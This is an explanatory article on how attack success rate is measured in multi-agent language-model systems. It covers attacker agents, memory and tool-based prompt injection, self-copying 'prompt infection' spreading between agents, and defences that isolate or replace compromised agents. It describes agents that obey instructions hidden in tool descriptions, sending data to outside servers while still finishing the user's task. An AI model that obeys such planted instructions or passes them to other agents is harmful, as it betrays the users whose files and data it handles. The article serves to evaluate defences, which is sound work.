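# Attack success rate in multi-agent AI systems: counting failing agents and counting failed tasks

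## Agents, rounds and attacks: what the measure is applied to

Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attempts to make an AI system misbehave succeed. For a single language model, it is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. In research on multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents exchange messages to carry out a task, ASR often means the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly after a given round of messages. An ASR of 40% may therefore mean that four attacks in ten worked, or that four agents in ten were giving wrong answers when the experimenters counted. Most per-agent figures come from tests published in 2025 and early 2026, on models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are better evidence about the measure than about current systems.

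In this literature, an agent is a language model with a role, a memory and often tools such as web search or a document reader. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two participants whose outputs can affect one another, through messages, shared records, joint decisions or delegated work. The number of models does not matter, so eight agents running on one model form a multi-agent system if they read each other's answers. Asking one model the same question eight times and keeping the most common answer does not create a multi-agent system, because no answer influences another.

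Some widely used coding tools already fit the definition. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested two of them, Claude Code and Codex, in which a lead agent can hand part of a job to sub-agents. In the Claude Code tests, Opus 5 was the lead agent and a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, searched the documents. The tests required the lead agent to delegate but otherwise left the products unchanged.

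### An example with eight agents

Most per-agent figures come from discussion groups, which are simpler than a coding tool. The example from here on is a group of eight agents that receive a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. Agents 1 to 5 are ordinary. Agents 6, 7 and 8 are attacker agents, which the experimenters have set up to argue for C. Every agent answers, reads what others have sent it, and answers again, for several rounds. A majority vote over all eight answers then determines the system's answer.

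The numbers follow published practice. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a defence of that name on conversations among eight agents, then tested it on groups of up to 80. The tests in *BlindGuard* (2025), a later defence, used exactly three compromised agents per system. Three attackers among eight agents is a high proportion (37.5%), and it leaves fewer agents to persuade than a single attacker would face.

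Researchers represent such a group as a graph, in which each agent is a node and each channel that carries one agent's messages to another is a link. Links have a direction, since agent 2 may read agent 1's messages without agent 1 reading agent 2's. A square table of zeros and ones, called the adjacency matrix, records all the links. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, which introduces a defence called XG-Guard, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a 1 in row 3, column 1 when agent 3 receives agent 1's output.

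Four layouts recur in the tests. In a chain, each agent talks only to the next one along. In a tree, messages branch out from a root. In a star, a hub talks to everyone else. A random layout places links by chance, at a density the experimenters choose; Wang and colleagues generated graphs at densities from 0.2 up to 1.0, where every pair of agents has a link. With eight agents, the chain, tree and star are equally dense, each with seven of the 28 possible links, but the distances between agents differ. The two ends of the chain are seven links apart, while no two agents in the star are more than two links apart.

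The damage an attacker does can depend on how the agents are connected. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put one attacker among six agents and had the group judge factual statements true or false over ten rounds. The average accuracy of the five ordinary agents fell from 93.5% to 84.2% in a chain and from 95.0% to 66.8% in a star. The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that highly connected groups are more vulnerable, because the complete graph, in which every agent reads every other, ended at 80.4%, above the ring (78.2%), the tree (75.0%) and the star.

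The attacker's position changed too. Judging by the centrality scores that Yu and colleagues report, the attacker was at the end of the chain and at the hub of the star. (The scores also imply that the star's outer agents were linked to their neighbours, which makes it denser than the plain star described above.) Some of the gap between 84% and 67% may therefore come from the attacker's position, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the group's shape.

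### What happens in a round

In round 0, each agent answers before it has read any messages. In the example, suppose all five ordinary agents answer B and the three attackers answer C. In round 1, every agent reads the answers and reasons that other agents have sent it, then answers again. Suppose agent 5 has links to two of the attackers and switches to C. In round 2, agent 5 sends out C with its own reasons, and agent 4, which has no link to any attacker, may switch to C after reading them.

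Agent 5 is now an "infected agent" in the terminology of *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines this as an agent that is not an attacker, answered correctly at round 0, and answers incorrectly at the later round in question. An ordinary agent that was already wrong at round 0 does not count as infected.

Papers differ on the order in which agents answer within a round. In NetSafe, all agents update at the same time. Each receives the question, its own previous answer and its neighbours' answers from the previous round, so a false claim can travel one link per round. In the formal description in G-Safeguard, agents answer in sequence, each after all the agents whose answers it reads, so a claim made at the start of a chain can reach the end within a single round.

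The difference affects any figure taken "after round 3". If an attacker sits at one end of an eight-agent chain and all agents update together, its claim can reach at most three other agents in three rounds. The remaining four could not have been misled yet, whatever model they run on. If the agents answer in sequence, all seven could have been misled by then. Answering in sequence requires a graph without loops, because if two agents read each other, each would have to answer after the other.

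At the end of a round, an aggregation rule turns the agents' answers into one answer for the system. Wang and colleagues list three such rules: a majority vote, a summary written by an agent, or the output of whichever agent answered last. The choice of rule affects the task result but not the messages exchanged up to that point.

### Three kinds of attack

The tests turn an agent into an attacker in three ways. In a prompt attack, the experimenters rewrite an agent's standing instructions so that it argues for a wrong answer. In a memory attack, they place false records among the material the agent draws on, and the agent passes on conclusions based on them. In a tool attack, an external tool returns text containing a hostile instruction, which the agent relays to the rest of the group.

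The papers call the first kind "prompt injection". Elsewhere in computer security, the term usually means hostile instructions hidden in a web page, an email or a document, which is closer to the third kind here. The example of the eight agents is a prompt attack on a multiple-choice question, the most common set-up in these studies. Wang and colleagues took such questions from two public collections, CSQA (common-sense questions) and MMLU (exam questions across many subjects). Their tool attacks have no right answer to vote for, so an agent fails by going along with a harmful action.

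In all three kinds, the experimenters choose which agents are the attackers before the conversation starts, so they can tell afterwards which wrong agents were wrong by design and which changed during the discussion.

### From counting attempts to counting agents

With a single model or agent, there is little doubt about what to count. *Breaking Agents* (2024), a study of attacks that make an agent malfunction, defines the attack success rate as the percentage of tasks the agent fails to complete under attack. Comparing this with the ordinary failure rate, measured without an attack, shows how much the attack added.

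This kind of count also works for groups of agents, as long as the thing counted stays the same. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Haiku 4.5 working alone adopted one type of planted falsehood on 22 of 180 facts (12.2%). When it worked as a sub-agent under Opus 5, the same attack succeeded on 20 of 180 (11.1%). The two rates can be compared directly because both are out of 180 facts.

The earliest multi-agent work followed this practice. In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) sent harmful requests to single models and to three multi-agent frameworks with two, five and seven agents, and counted the requests that succeeded. They graded success on three levels: the system did not refuse, it produced partly harmful content, or it described the harmful behaviour in full. On their own set of requests, GPT-3.5 alone reached the strictest level 15.3% of the time, compared with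 40.3% for ChatDev, a simulated software company of seven agents running on the same model.

Tian and colleagues read this as evidence that success rises with the number of agents. But the comparison doesn't isolate the number of agents, since each group size came with a different framework, and their general rule allowed an attack ten conversational steps against a group but only five against a single agent. They also described a "domino effect", in which one agent that gives way causes others to do the same. Their success rate did not measure this effect, because a request counted as one success whether it succeeded against one agent of seven or all seven, if the output was equally harmful. They had to show the effect by printing a sample conversation.

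NetSafe provided a way to measure this in October 2024. For each agent and each round, Yu and colleagues computed the share of questions the agent answered correctly, then averaged those shares over the ordinary agents. They called the result joint accuracy and did not use the term attack success rate. But the unit had changed, because one question put to six agents, five of them ordinary, now produced five observations per round where Tian and colleagues would have recorded one.

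In *Prompt Infection*, a paper from the same month, Lee and Tiwari (2024) used both ways of counting to study hostile instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. For applications built as a line of agents, they reported a success rate per run. In a simulated scam, for example, the attack succeeded if the last agent produced the malicious output while keeping the hostile instruction hidden. For a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, they counted infected agents at each turn. With one agent infected at the start, all agents in the town of 10 were infected by turn 4.7 on average, and all in the town of 50 by about turn 11. The number of infected agents rose steeply and then flattened as uninfected agents ran out, much as in an epidemic.

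That spread depended on the attack pushing the hostile text up the ranking agents use to retrieve memories. Without this boost, the number of infected agents soon dropped to zero. A success rate measured only at the end of such a run would show that the attack failed, but not that it had briefly spread.

G-Safeguard combined the name and the new unit in 2025, when it reported the share of agents that had gone wrong and called it attack success rate. NetSafe, an earlier paper by several of the same authors, had reported the share of agents that were right. BlindGuard, XG-Guard and INFA-Guard adopted much of G-Safeguard's test design, including reporting the figure after round 3.

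NetSafe's star shows why such a count is useful. After three rounds, the ordinary agents' accuracy had dropped from 95.0% to 80.3%, or roughly four agents right out of five. If exactly one of the five had switched to a wrong answer on a question, a vote of all six agents would still have gone four to two for the correct answer, and a measure of final answers would have recorded no harm. The average does not show how many questions fit this pattern, since the errors may have been concentrated on a few of them. Seven rounds later, accuracy was 66.8%. Tracking individual agents would have revealed the decline from round 1 onwards.

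Pan and colleagues attach a round number to the rate because errors can pass between agents through messages, so the rate depends on when it is measured. Zhou and colleagues add evidence that misled agents also spread errors. They let attackers start the process, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also dealt with infected agents. Where infected agents remained, the share of failing agents after round 3 was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks. Agents kept failing after the original attackers were removed, and those agents could not have been identified from the final answer alone.

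The older meaning is still in use. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), which compares single agents with multi-agent systems on the web, computes the attack success rate from trials, where a trial is one complete run of the system against one attack. A run of the eight-agent example would count as a single outcome, whether one ordinary agent had switched to C or all five had.

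## How the share of failing agents is calculated

### The definition and the formula

In a note beneath the main results of the G-Safeguard paper, Wang and colleagues define attack success rate as "the proportion of agents that exhibit malicious or incorrect behaviors". Zhou and colleagues repeat this wording in the INFA-Guard paper and credit it to G-Safeguard. Pan and colleagues use the same definition for XG-Guard and write the rate after round 3 as ASR@3.

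The sentence mentions neither rounds nor tasks, but every published figure belongs to one round and pools the answers to many tasks. In full, the rate after round t is:

ASR@t = [ Σ_q Σ_i f(i, q, t) ] ÷ (n × Q)

In this formula, n is the number of counted agents and Q is the number of tasks. The term f(i, q, t) is 1 if agent i fails on task q at round t, and 0 if it does not. The double sum adds up the failures over all counted agents and all tasks. A mistake made without an attacker's influence also makes f equal to 1.

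Suppose a group answers 60 questions and the experimenters count the answers of five of its agents. Each round then yields 300 answers, and if 129 of them are wrong, the rate for that round is 43%.

The formula does not include the number of attacker agents. Attackers raise the rate by misleading other agents, and also directly if the experimenters count them among the n agents.

### Whether the attackers count

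Read literally, the definition includes agents that were instructed to argue for a wrong answer, because they do behave maliciously. But these agents don't show how far an attack spread, since they were set up to be wrong from the start.

In the eight-agent example, suppose agent 5 has switched to C and agents 1 to 4 still answer B. One of the five ordinary agents is failing, so the rate without the attackers is 1/5, or 20%. With the three attackers in both the numerator and the denominator, it is 4/8, or 50%. The gap depends on how many ordinary agents have gone wrong:

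| Ordinary agents answering C | Rate over the 5 ordinary agents | Rate over all 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

When three of eight agents are attackers, counting them makes the rate at least 37.5%, even if the attack misleads no other agent. Each misled agent then adds 12.5 percentage points, instead of the 20 it would add if only the five ordinary agents were counted. For a group of *N* agents that includes *a* attackers that always fail, a rate *R* over all agents converts to (*N* × *R* − *a*) ÷ (*N* − *a*) over the ordinary agents.

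Counting the attackers as failing agents makes defences look weaker. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on CSQA with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, G-Safeguard cut the attack success rate after round 3 from 79.3% to 26.3%, a reduction of two thirds. If those figures cover five ordinary agents in groups with three attackers, including the attackers would change them to 87.1% and 53.9%, a reduction of a little over a third, with no change in any agent's behaviour.

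None of the three papers states whether its rate includes the attackers, but some of the published rates are too low to include them. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, undefended Qwen3 groups worked on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the rate after round 1 was 3.3%. If attackers were counted, a single one that always answered wrongly would have put a group of eight at 12.5% or above. Larger groups do not explain the low rate, because it would require at least 30 agents for every attacker, and Zhou and colleagues treat groups of 20 and 50 as a separate test of scale.

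On GSM8K, counting an attacker might not always raise the rate. INFA-Guard took its attacker instructions from G-Safeguard, and for these maths problems the attacker is instructed to contradict the other agents but isn't given a particular wrong answer to defend, so it might sometimes state the right number.

The exam questions in MMLU mostly close the loophole because each attacker receives a set answer to defend. Wang and colleagues still report a rate of 3.97% at round 0 for undefended groups running on DeepSeek-V3 in a random layout. In their tests with 20, 35 and 50 agents, the rate at round 0 was exactly zero, which would be impossible if the count included agents set up to be wrong from the start.

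Pan and colleagues' figures also indicate how many agents they counted. They report 56 rates for CSQA and MMLU, covering four layouts and seven conditions, and each matches a whole number out of 300 after rounding. For example, the undefended chain's rate is 43.00% on CSQA (129 out of 300) and 34.33% on MMLU (103 out of 300). Sixty tasks with five counted agents would produce this pattern. With the same 60 tasks, counting eight agents would give 480 answers, and no whole number out of 480 comes to 43.00% (206 gives 42.9% and 207 gives 43.1%). The paper does not state the number of tasks, so 60 is also an inference.

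The published numbers alone make it very likely that all three papers normally leave the attackers out of the count, so an ASR@3 of 40% means that two in five ordinary agents failed. The direct way to confirm this is to read a scoring script, and Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues have both released code.

### Infected agents as a separate count

Leaving out the attackers still does not isolate the effect of the attack, because some ordinary agents are wrong before they read anything. Zhou and colleagues' infected agents exclude them by definition. In symbols, the set of infected agents at round k is:

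I_k = { agents i outside the attacker set, with J(i, 0) = 1 and J(i, k) = 0 }

J is a judging function that returns 1 when an agent's answer is sound and 0 when the attack has succeeded. Zhou and colleagues use these sets to train their detector, but their results tables show the broader rate, which counts every failing agent.

Agents can also leave the set of corrupted agents, although Wang and colleagues' formal description assumes that the set only grows from one round to the next. In their undefended chains of GPT-4o agents working on GSM8K, the share of wrong agents fell from 14.16% at round 0 to 10.92% after round 1, so some agents had corrected themselves.

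The counts diverge in a variant of the eight-agent example. Agent 1 is wrong at round 0 and stays wrong. Agent 5 switches to C in round 1, agent 4 switches in round 2, and agent 5 returns to B in round 3.

After round 3, agents 1 and 4 are wrong, so ASR@3 is 2/5, or 40%. Only agent 4 is infected, out of four ordinary agents that started out right and could have been infected, so the infected share is 1/4, or 25%. Over the whole conversation, the attack infected two of those four agents, or 50%. Zhou and colleagues also define this cumulative set, as the union of the infected sets over all rounds.

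Epidemiologists face the same choice when they study household outbreaks. Their secondary attack rate is the number of new cases among the first patients' contacts, divided by the number of those contacts who could have caught the disease, so neither number includes the first patients. If three members of a household of eight bring an infection home and one of the other five falls ill, the rate is 1/5, or 20%, as in the table above.

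Unlike ASR, a secondary attack rate covers a period, so a contact who falls ill and recovers still counts as a case. Its denominator should also exclude contacts known to be immune or already ill. The cumulative figure of 50% is therefore the closest equivalent in the example. ASR@3 is closer to what epidemiologists call prevalence, the share of people who are ill at a given moment, except that it also includes agents that were wrong before they had read any messages.

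Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, an agent is infected if its answer changes from right to wrong, whatever the cause. They argue that every infected agent must read an attacker or another infected agent, but their short proof doesn't account for ordinary agents that were wrong from the start. Suppose agent 2, an ordinary agent, makes a mistake at round 0, and agent 3, which reads only agent 2, changes its right answer to match. Agent 3 now counts as infected, but agent 2 doesn't, because it was never right. Running the same questions without an attack would show how often such switches happen anyway.

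### What each defence does to the agents

All three defences inspect the conversation between rounds and then intervene, but the interventions differ, and so does what is left to count.

At the end of each round, G-Safeguard estimates the probability that each agent has been corrupted. It then deletes the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so no other agent reads their answers in the next round. A flagged agent keeps its incoming links, continues to answer, and can still recover. For example, if G-Safeguard flags agent 5 after it has switched to C, agent 5 still reads the answers of agents 1 to 4 and may return to B. The rate would then fall from 20% to zero because agent 5 actually changed its answer. G-Safeguard needs some conversation to analyse before it can act, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that by the time it identifies an attacker, the attacker has already corrupted some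 of the other agents.

XG-Guard gives each agent an anomaly score and cuts the links of the three highest-scoring agents in both directions. (*BlindGuard*, whose settings Pan and colleagues follow, describes the same two-way cut in words, but its formula deletes links in only one direction.) An isolated agent receives no further messages from the others. If agent 5 is isolated while it answers C, the other agents can no longer change its answer, and it may add 20 points to every later rate. If an ordinary agent is isolated while it answers B, the others can't change its answer either, which helps keep the rate down even though the agent no longer takes part in the discussion.

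The number three matters because BlindGuard's tests place exactly three attackers in each group. If XG-Guard's tests do the same, an ordinary agent loses its links for every attacker the detector misses. Pan and colleagues grade detection with AUROC, which reaches 100% when every attacker ranks above every ordinary agent. XG-Guard scored 87.11% on CSQA in a chain. The spacing of the published scores suggests that Pan and colleagues computed them from the yes-or-no flags. If so, the defence caught 151 of 180 attackers and wrongly cut off 29 of 300 ordinary agents.

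Isolating agents tends to keep the share of failing agents near its starting value. In Wang and colleagues' CSQA tests with GPT-4o-mini in a random layout, the rate without a defence rose from 28.75% at round 0 to 54.23% after round 3, while groups protected by G-Safeguard ended at 29.37%. Cutting every link between agents at the start would probably have scored about as well, since agents that read nothing from each other have little reason to change their answers. But it would also have ended the discussion, which the share of failing agents does not measure.

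INFA-Guard keeps the network intact. It replaces each attacker it detects with a copy of the agent it rates least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. The copy also reuses the trusted agent's reply for the current round. Agents that it classifies as infected stay in place, but a separate language model rewrites their replies to remove misleading content.

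### The same answers, different rates

A defence that removes or copies agents can change the rate even if no remaining agent changes its answer. The table below starts from the earlier moment when agents 1 to 4 answer B, and agent 5 and the attackers (agents 6, 7 and 8) answer C. Agents 1 to 5 give these same answers in every row where they are counted.

| Intervention and counting rule | Failing agents | Rate |
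|---|---|---|
| No intervention, ordinary agents counted | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Agent 5 leaves the count | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Agent 1 leaves the count by mistake | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| No intervention, all eight agents counted | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Attackers leave, everyone still present counted | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Copies of agent 1 replace the attackers, all eight counted | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| Copies of agent 5 replace the attackers, all eight counted | 4 of 8 | 50% |

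The last four rows show how much the share depends on the counting rule. A paper that counts every agent present could report a drop from 50% to 12.5% even though no misled agent recovered. Copying can also work against a defence, because if the detector trusts agent 5 by mistake, copying that agent turns one misled agent into four.

When the number of removed agents varies between tasks, the share of failing agents also depends on how the tasks are combined. Suppose one of five counted agents fails on the first task, and on the second task the defence has removed three agents and one of the remaining two fails. Pooling the answers gives 2/7, or 28.6%, while averaging the two tasks' rates (20% and 50%) gives 35%. The two methods always agree when every task has the same number of counted agents, so the written definition did not need to specify one for that case.

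Clinical trials usually handle the equivalent problem with intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all patients in the groups they were first assigned to, even if they later abandon the treatment. For agents, this would mean setting the list of counted agents at round 0 and keeping it unchanged to the end. An isolated agent would stay on the list with its latest answer, and copies would never be added.

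Pan and colleagues appear to have counted all 300 non-attacking agents, including the 29 that were wrongly isolated. XG-Guard's published rate for CSQA in a chain is 21.67%, which matches 65 out of 300. Without the 29 isolated agents the total would be 271, and no whole number out of 271 gives that rate. The total would also be 300 if Pan and colleagues had counted the five agents still connected in each group, including any attackers the detector had missed. But DOMINANT, one of the weaker detectors in the same comparison, missed 124 of the 180 attackers by the same arithmetic. Those attackers alone would have pushed its rate above 41%, and the published rate is 26.33%.

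The evidence for INFA-Guard is mixed. A percentage of 300 answers, rounded to one decimal place, always ends in .0, .3 or .7. Zhou and colleagues report 15 rates for undefended Qwen3 groups and 15 with INFA-Guard running, and 14 in each set end that way. The number of counted answers evidently stayed at 300 when copies replaced the attackers, so the count excluded the copies.

In the GPT-4o-mini runs under tool attack, INFA-Guard's rates over the three rounds were 6.2%, 3.1% and 2.1%, which cannot all be shares of 300. They fit 30, 15 and 10 out of 480, the total if all eight agents, including copies, are counted in each of the 60 tasks. Three figures are too few to establish that the rates were calculated this way. If they were, and all ten remaining failures were among the original ordinary agents, the final rate for those agents would be 3.3% instead of 2.1%.

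Even with a fixed list of agents, the rate depends on whether replies are scored before or after they are rewritten. INFA-Guard's formula overwrites an infected agent's reply in the round in which the agent gave it. GPT-4o does the rewriting, and its instructions tell it to give the correct answer. It is a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, which the agents run on in half of the tests. If agent 5 answers C and GPT-4o changes the reply to B, the rate is 20% before the rewrite and zero after it. Zhou and colleagues do not say which version they score.

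The distinction matters less in earlier rounds, because agent 5's next answer shows whether it has recovered. After round 3 there is no next answer, and a rate based on rewritten replies would partly measure how well GPT-4o answers the questions. Zhou and colleagues switched off INFA-Guard's components one at a time, and the rate after round 3 rose most, to 12.9%, when they removed the step that replaces attackers and rewrites replies. Scoring each agent's own reply before the rewrite would show how much of that step's benefit comes from agents that stayed correct or recovered.

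## What counts as a failure by one agent

Wang and colleagues' definition includes two kinds of failure, malicious behaviour and incorrect answers, and either can occur without the other. An agent can get a question wrong with no attacker present. It can also carry out an attacker's instruction and still complete the user's task.

### Malicious behaviour and incorrect answers

Agents 1, 3, 4 and 5 are ordinary agents from the group of eight, where the correct answer is B and the attackers argue for C. Agent 1 answers D before reading any messages and keeps that answer. Agent 5 starts with B and switches to C after reading the attackers' messages. Agent 3 answers B in every round, but its messages repeat the attackers' case for C. Agent 4 is in a different test, a tool attack, where it follows an instruction hidden in a tool's output and sends a private file to a stranger.

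| Agent's behaviour | Failing agent? | Infected agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: wrong from the start | Yes | No |
| Agent 5: misled into an error | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 4: carries out a harmful instruction | Yes | Yes, if it resisted at round 0 |
| Agent 3: repeats a falsehood but answers correctly | No | No |

In practice, each test uses only half of the definition. Tests of tool attacks count harmful actions, and the other tests count wrong answers. An average across tests combines the two. Zhou and colleagues report that INFA-Guard reduces the attack success rate "by an average of 33%". This figure matches the mean, in percentage points, of the ten reductions in their main results, which include a 65.4-point drop in harmful tool use and an 11.3-point drop in wrong answers to school maths problems.

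Agents 1 and 5 add equally to the rate, although only agent 5 shows any effect of the attack. On CSQA and MMLU, where each attacker has a set answer to defend, the experimenters could partly separate the two cases by counting only the agents that give the attackers' answer. This would exclude agent 1, which answered D, but it would still count agents that choose C unprompted and could miss agents that the attack confuses into switching from B to D.

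Agent 3, which argues for C but answers B, never counts as a failure, yet its messages could still mislead other agents. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied discussions among three copies of a small open model, with no attackers, and edited the messages that the agents received. When agents running on Qwen3.5-9B saw only the answers of the agents that disagreed with them, the odds of the rival answer against their own rose by a factor of about 1.8. When they saw only the reasoning, the factor was about 3.7. Those messages came from agents that argued for the answer they gave, so the result may not carry over to Agent 3. If it does, counting only final answers leaves out the reasoning, which is the more persuasive part of the message.

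### The ordinary error rate

Many agents are wrong before an attacker has said anything to them. In Wang and colleagues' CSQA tests with GPT-4o-mini in a chain, the attack success rate rose 16.87 points, from 29.06% at round 0 to 45.93% after round 3, so well over half of the final rate was there at the start. With G-Safeguard running, the rate rose by less than a point, from 26.88% to 27.50%, though the final figure alone would suggest that the attack still succeeds against more than a quarter of the agents.

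The rise also gives a minimum for the number of agents misled. At round 0, 70.94% of the answers were right, so a net loss of 16.87 points means that at least 23.8% of those right answers were lost. The actual share could be higher because each agent that corrected a wrong answer offsets one that abandoned a right answer.

Across the undefended groups in Wang and colleagues' tests, the starting level ranged from 18.66% to 33.91% on CSQA, from 3.97% to 23.33% on MMLU and from 6.25% to 14.16% on GSM8K. It can differ between layouts even for the same model. GPT-4o agents started at 18.66% on CSQA in a tree and at 28.57% in a star. The layout cannot affect answers that agents give before reading any messages, so the two groups presumably got different questions.

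Whether the star or the tree looks more vulnerable depends on whether we compare their rates or the increases in those rates. After round 3, the star had the higher rate, at 40.95% compared with 34.00% for the tree, but the tree's rate had risen more, by 15.34 points compared with 12.38.

For tool attacks, ignorance can't explain failures at round 0, because these tests have no question to get wrong. LLaMA-3.1-70b agents in a chain started at 50.00% and ended at 69.61%, while GPT-4o-mini agents started at 3.07%. Most likely, ordinary agents also see the tool's output at round 0, and half of the LLaMA agents obeyed the hidden instruction without encouragement from others. If so, subtracting the round 0 rate from LLaMA's result would exclude agents that the attack had compromised. GPT-4o-mini's rate started low partly because Wang and colleagues built the test from cases in which the attack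 had already failed against that model.

### What discussion does without attackers

Even on exam questions, subtracting the round-0 rate is only a partial correction. It removes the errors agents bring into the discussion, but agents also make and fix errors during it.

Wang and colleagues' maths tests show the correcting effect. LLaMA-3.1-70b agents in a chain were wrong on 13.40% of GSM8K answers at round 0 and 9.38% after round 1, although attackers were contradicting them. Across the maths tests, the error rate fell after round 1 in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and layout without a defence. A second attempt, or seeing another agent's working, evidently corrected more answers than the attackers corrupted.

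The LLaMA chain's failure rate fell from 13.40% at round 0 to 11.74% after round 3, but this 1.66-point drop doesn't show that the attackers improved the group's maths. If the same agents would have reached 8% without attackers, the attack would have raised the final rate by 3.74 points by preventing corrections that the agents would otherwise have made.

Other experiments without attackers found the opposite effect. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, mixed stronger and weaker models and found that agents often switched from correct to incorrect answers after reading the others, even when stronger models were the majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran groups of ten identical agents on harder maths and science questions. Their "vulnerability rate", which tracks how often correct reasoning breaks down after an agent reads its peers,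 reached 70% in the worst configuration. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), accuracy mostly fluctuated or levelled off over successive rounds. A single fixed correction for the effect of discussion would not fit all of these results.

Batra and colleagues separated the effect of repeated questioning from the effect of discussion. In a control condition, each agent answered the same questions for the same number of rounds but never saw the other agents' replies. Repeated questioning alone lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B. With discussion, all three agents gave the same wrong answer after three rounds more often than in the control, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. In a security test, some of those agents would have counted as infected, although nobody had attacked them.

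The proper comparison is a no-attack run, in which the same system works on the same tasks for the same number of rounds without attackers. The attack's effect after round 3 is the difference between the two runs' failure rates among ordinary agents at that point. If 46% of ordinary agents fail with attackers present and 33% fail without them, the attack added 13 percentage points, whatever the rate was at round 0.

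Such a run requires deciding whether to fill the attackers' places in the network. If ordinary agents fill them, the layout stays the same, and the comparison measures the effect of replacing three honest agents with three hostile ones. If the places stay empty, the comparison measures the effect of adding attackers, but the network changes too. For example, in a star with an attacker at the hub, an empty hub would leave the other agents with no one to talk to. In either case, the comparison should count the same five ordinary agents in both runs.

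Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues include a no-attack run in their results tables. Pan and colleagues trained XG-Guard on conversations without attackers, so they had the data to calculate an ordinary error rate for each round.

*Breaking Agents*, a 2024 study of malfunctioning single agents, reports failure rates with and without an attack. Agents built on GPT-3.5-Turbo failed 15.3% of their tasks without an attack, 26.4% with an injected command to do something irrelevant, and 59.4% with an injected command to keep repeating their last action. The two attacks raised the failure rate by 11.1 and 44.1 percentage points.

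However, the paper uses "failure rate" and "attack success rate" interchangeably, and labels the 15.3% an attack success rate although no attack took place. With agents running on Claude-2, an attack that replaced letters with similar-looking symbols has a success rate of 8.2%, below the 10.5% of tasks that the same agents failed without it. Because any failed task counts as a successful attack, the 26.4% does not measure how often agents carried out the irrelevant command.

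### Who decides that an agent has failed

On multiple-choice and maths questions, an answer key leaves little room for dispute about whether an agent failed, provided a program can find the agent's answer in its reply. Batra and colleagues scored replies with no readable answer as incorrect, and noticed that these were most common at round 0. Including them would have raised the starting error rate and made the discussion look more useful than it was, so for their comparisons of group accuracy the researchers kept only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer at the start and at the end. Bertalanič and Fortuna found in a pilot that a limit of 350 tokens (short pieces of text) per reply caused widespread formatting failures on science questions, especially with one of the three models, so they raised the limit to 1,024. An attack that made agents ramble could likewise raise the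 failure rate without leading them to a wrong answer.

When answers are free text, researchers often use a language model to judge them. Zhou and colleagues do this only in their memory tests. GPT-4o-mini receives the agent's answer and the correct one, and must output 1 if they mean the same and 0 if they do not. In half of those tests the agents also run on GPT-4o-mini, so the same model produces and grades the answers, though it grades them against the correct answer.

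*Breaking Agents* has the attacked agent review its own steps and decide whether it completed the task. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and found few mistakes. But when an agent wrongly decides that it completed the task, the attack counts as unsuccessful.

The most direct evidence of a harmful action is what happened on the computer. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, hid malicious instructions in the descriptions that tell an agent how to use its tools. They gave single agents ordinary requests in an isolated environment. Scripts then collected file changes and server logs, and people checked them. An attack counted as successful only if it left its intended trace, such as a new file or data sent to an outside server. They ran 32 test cases five times on each of eight models.

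Liu and colleagues also recorded whether the agent did what the user had asked. Averaged over six categories of risk, GPT-4o carried out the malicious instruction in 99.7% of runs and completed the user's request in 99.8%, so a user who looked only at the finished work would not have noticed the attack. If attack success meant task failure, as it does in *Breaking Agents*, the attack success rate for the same runs would have been about 0.2%. The two criteria in "malicious or incorrect" can therefore give almost opposite results for the same behaviour.

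Checking effects still requires a rule about when to check. Some DeepSeek and Claude agents in these tests carried out the harmful instruction, saw that the outcome contradicted the user's goal, and tried to undo it. If an agent deletes a file and then restores it, the final check might find no trace of the deletion, but an agent could not take back data it had sent to a stranger. A low attack success rate can also reflect a lack of skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks on Qwen3 32B, which carried out only 15% of those involving system commands, sometimes failed because the model could not follow all the steps in the attacker's instructions.

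### Errors by model judges

A judge can fail a sound answer or pass a bad one, and both errors change the measured attack success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used safety judges with 6,642 human labels on four models' replies to harmful requests under several kinds of attack. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, one judge's score for ranking harmful replies above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

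These results overstate how often judges err in general. To save labour, the researchers had people label only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed most plain refusals, which any judge would get right, and left a higher share of difficult cases. The task is also harder than the one in INFA-Guard's memory test, because a safety judge has no correct answer to compare the reply with.

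The study's finding about false alarms applies more widely. One attack, best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 replies to the same request and succeeds if the judge flags any of them as harmful, so each extra reply gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless one. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people also considered harmful.

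Averaging over agents keeps a judge's errors from building up. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of sound answers, about 5% of sound agents will be counted as failures, however many agents there are. If a task instead counted as failed whenever at least one of five agents failed, about 23% of tasks with five sound answers would be wrongly counted as failures, assuming the errors are independent.

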